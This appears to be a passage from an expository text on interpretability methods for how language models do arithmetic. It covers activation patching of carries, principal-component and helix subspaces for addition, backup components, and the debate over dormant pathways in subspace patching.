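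The high score also isn't evidence that the carry was there. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that copying the last layer's whole output at the final position has exactly the same effect on the model's output as replacing the entire input. The only step after that layer is a fixed conversion into token scores, so the model has to give the source input's answer. This would happen even if the model had memorised every product and never represented a carry.

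Patching earlier layers is informative because later layers can still read the other positions and overwrite the copied value. For column 4, the score at the same space was 0.15 after layer 4, so most of the 0.85 to 0.95 score comes from the last layer.

The carry into column 4 appears first at the neighbouring position, the space before the column-5 digit. This makes sense because the model writes column 5 first and needs the carry into column 4 to compute the carry into column 5. But patching there worked in fewer than 40% of cases, so part of the carry may be elsewhere.

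Even for column 3, the copied activation could contain either the carry or the column's total after the carry, because the paired products have the same column sum. In the example, a copied carry of 5 and a copied total of 57 both give a digit of 7. Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using pairs whose column sums have different last digits. If the source had a column sum of 54, a copied carry would still give 52 + 5 = 57 and a digit of 7, while a copied total of 59 would give a 9. The ring's order suggests that the activation contains the carry at layer 3, but this evidence is only correlational.

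### Testing a subspace found by principal component analysis

A network may not use the directions that principal component analysis finds. To test a group of these directions, an analyst can keep only the subspace they span and see whether the behaviour survives, then remove only that subspace and see whether the behaviour disappears. Random subspaces of the same dimension provide a comparison.

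Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, used this approach on Llama-3-8B-instruct. Each prompt had five examples of adding a hidden number, such as 12 → 17 and 40 → 45, followed by a new number. The hidden number ranged from 1 to 30, and the model answered correctly 87% of the time.

The researchers averaged each attention head's output over many prompts with the same k, then added these averages to the residual stream of a prompt without examples. For three heads they used the average for a particular k. For 30 others they used the average over all values of k, a form of mean ablation that removes information about k but keeps general information, such as the fact that the answer should be a number. The model then added the right k in 79% of cases.

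For each of the three heads, six principal components explained 97% of the variance between the 30 averages. Because 30 points can vary in at most 29 dimensions, this is weaker evidence of low-dimensional structure than the output's 128 dimensions suggest. The intervention is better evidence, since accuracy fell only from 79% to 76% when the researchers kept just the six-dimensional part of each head's output.

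Combinations of the six directions follow waves in k with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. Hu and colleagues proposed that the four with periods up to 10 represent the units digit of k and the other two represent its rough size. When they kept only the units directions of the most important head, the units digit was usually right even when the full answer was wrong. When they removed these directions, most answers had the wrong units digit.

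Removing the period-2 direction alone had little effect, even on whether answers were correctly odd or even. Hu and colleagues suggest that this property is easy to recover, since guessing is right half the time. The period-10 directions could also supply it, because the units digit determines whether a number is odd or even.

The three heads are important, but the model can solve some problems without them. Mean-ablating them in ordinary five-example prompts cut accuracy from 87% to 43%. The researchers also ablated 20 random sets of three other heads from the original 33, and accuracy stayed at 86% or higher in 95% of these tests. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, the best three heads recovered only 29% accuracy, and only one of them showed clear waves.

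These subspaces represent the number to be added, not a carry. To test a carry subspace in the same way, an analyst would average activations over sums with the same carry and digit pair, then check whether removing the subspace causes the specific errors expected from a lost carry.

### A helix against principal components

A subspace can also have a shape that the analyst specifies in advance. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models represent a number a on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. Its coordinates are

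a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This gives nine coordinates. The line tracks the number's size, and the circle with T = 10 tracks its last digit. At each layer, the researchers used linear regression to predict the activation at the number's token from these coordinates.

To test the fit, they ran the language model GPT-J on problems of the form a′ + b and replaced the activation for a′ with the helix's prediction for a. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer to a + b, averaged over 100 pairs. They compared the helix with the real activation for a and with its first nine principal components. The table gives the best layer for each method.

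| Task | Real activation | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the real activation's effect, and the principal components recovered 73%. Both methods use nine dimensions, so the helix seems to capture more of what the model uses for addition. But the helix does worse on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, so the activations must contain something useful for these tasks that the helix leaves out.

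Several checks make overfitting unlikely. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no causal effect, and testing on numbers left out of the fit made no meaningful difference. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

The researchers think the model adds by turning the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. At some layers, nine coordinates based on a + b fitted the activation at the last token better than 27 principal components. When the researchers kept about 1% of the model's neurons and mean-ablated the rest, the model still completed 80% of prompts. Replacing the inputs to the kept neurons with values from a helix-based formula preserved most of this performance.

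Subhash acknowledges in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, a post accompanying the paper, that the researchers could not isolate the exact calculation that combines the two helices. The results were also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B than for GPT-J.

In the post's analysis of GPT-J's mistakes, 45.7% of wrong answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The researchers tested whether the answers that were 10 too low came from forgotten carries, and rejected that explanation. They think the model instead makes mistakes when it converts the helix into an answer, since numbers 10 apart have the same position on three of the four circles.

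### Backups and unnatural activations

An ablation can have no effect even when the network normally uses the component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component stops working. If a backup head supplied the carry after an ablation, the answer would stay correct and the analyst could wrongly conclude that the original head did nothing. The analyst can check for this by ablating the suspected backup as well, or by holding later components at their original outputs while measuring the ablated head's direct contribution.

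Interventions can also have effects that would never occur in normal use. Goodfire's test with greatly enlarged circles shows that later layers can respond to a signal, but it doesn't show that they respond the same way at the signal's natural strength.

Patching a direction may create an impossible combination even if each value is normal on its own. For example, the digits 1 and 2 never produce a carry-out, so patching one into their column without changing the digits makes the activations contradictory. Carry-in is safer to patch because any digit pair can occur with or without it, except in the units column.

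### Dormant pathways

A subspace patch can produce exactly the predicted answer through a route the network does not use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that turns its input x into three values, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus the third, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so only the third determines the output.

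Suppose an analyst patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction midway between the first two axes. The two activations, (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), differ by 4 on the first axis. The patch splits this difference equally between the first two axes, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5, although the patch left the third value unchanged. The patch used the difference on the first axis, which normally has no effect on the output, to activate a normally dormant pathway through the second.

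Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt named two people, such as Mary and John, and ended just before the name of the person John was giving something to. The model had to supply the other name, "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen answer. They tried to change the information about which name came first, and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the average preference reversed.

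| What they patched, in layer 8 | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

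As in the tiny network, the MLP direction works much less well without the part that has no effect on its own. Patching the whole MLP does not help. The researchers could still find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They recommend working in the residual stream, since every update at a position passes through it. They also recommend using other evidence to check what a direction does.

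Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a component that those weights ignore. In the tiny network, they remove this component from the third axis, which alone carries the input to the output. Patching from 5 into 1 then gives only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the correct direction.

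That result depends on leaving the vector shortened. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1. Restoring that length gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues claim it would increase the loss. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled to length 1. With a single output, only one direction can affect the result, so this test can't separate good directions from bad ones in such a small network.

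Wu and colleagues' objection to the measure of success is more convincing. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. Patching the MLP switched 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything there. Makelov and colleagues counter that a single component responsible for half the preference matters, because three such components together could change the answer. The two groups largely agree on the measurements, since Wu and colleagues' own trained directions switched about 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

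Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why patching along a trained direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole if the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose the activation changes by (1, 0) and the output rises by 1 per unit of either coordinate. Patching the whole change then has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207.

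If the output responded only to the second coordinate, patching the whole change would do nothing, but patching along the direction halfway between the two axes would still have an effect of 0.5 through the dormant pathway. Training that always rewards a larger effect favours such directions. In one example, patching a trained direction in the last activation of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. Across the experiments, training the direction to match the effect that the network itself produces removed most of the excess.

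Patching the whole activation is therefore the natural baseline for a trained carry direction. If patching the direction changes more digits than patching the whole activation, that doesn't show that the direction isolates the carry better. Principal components and helix fits are less prone to this problem because researchers fit them to the activations without rewarding a larger effect on the answer.
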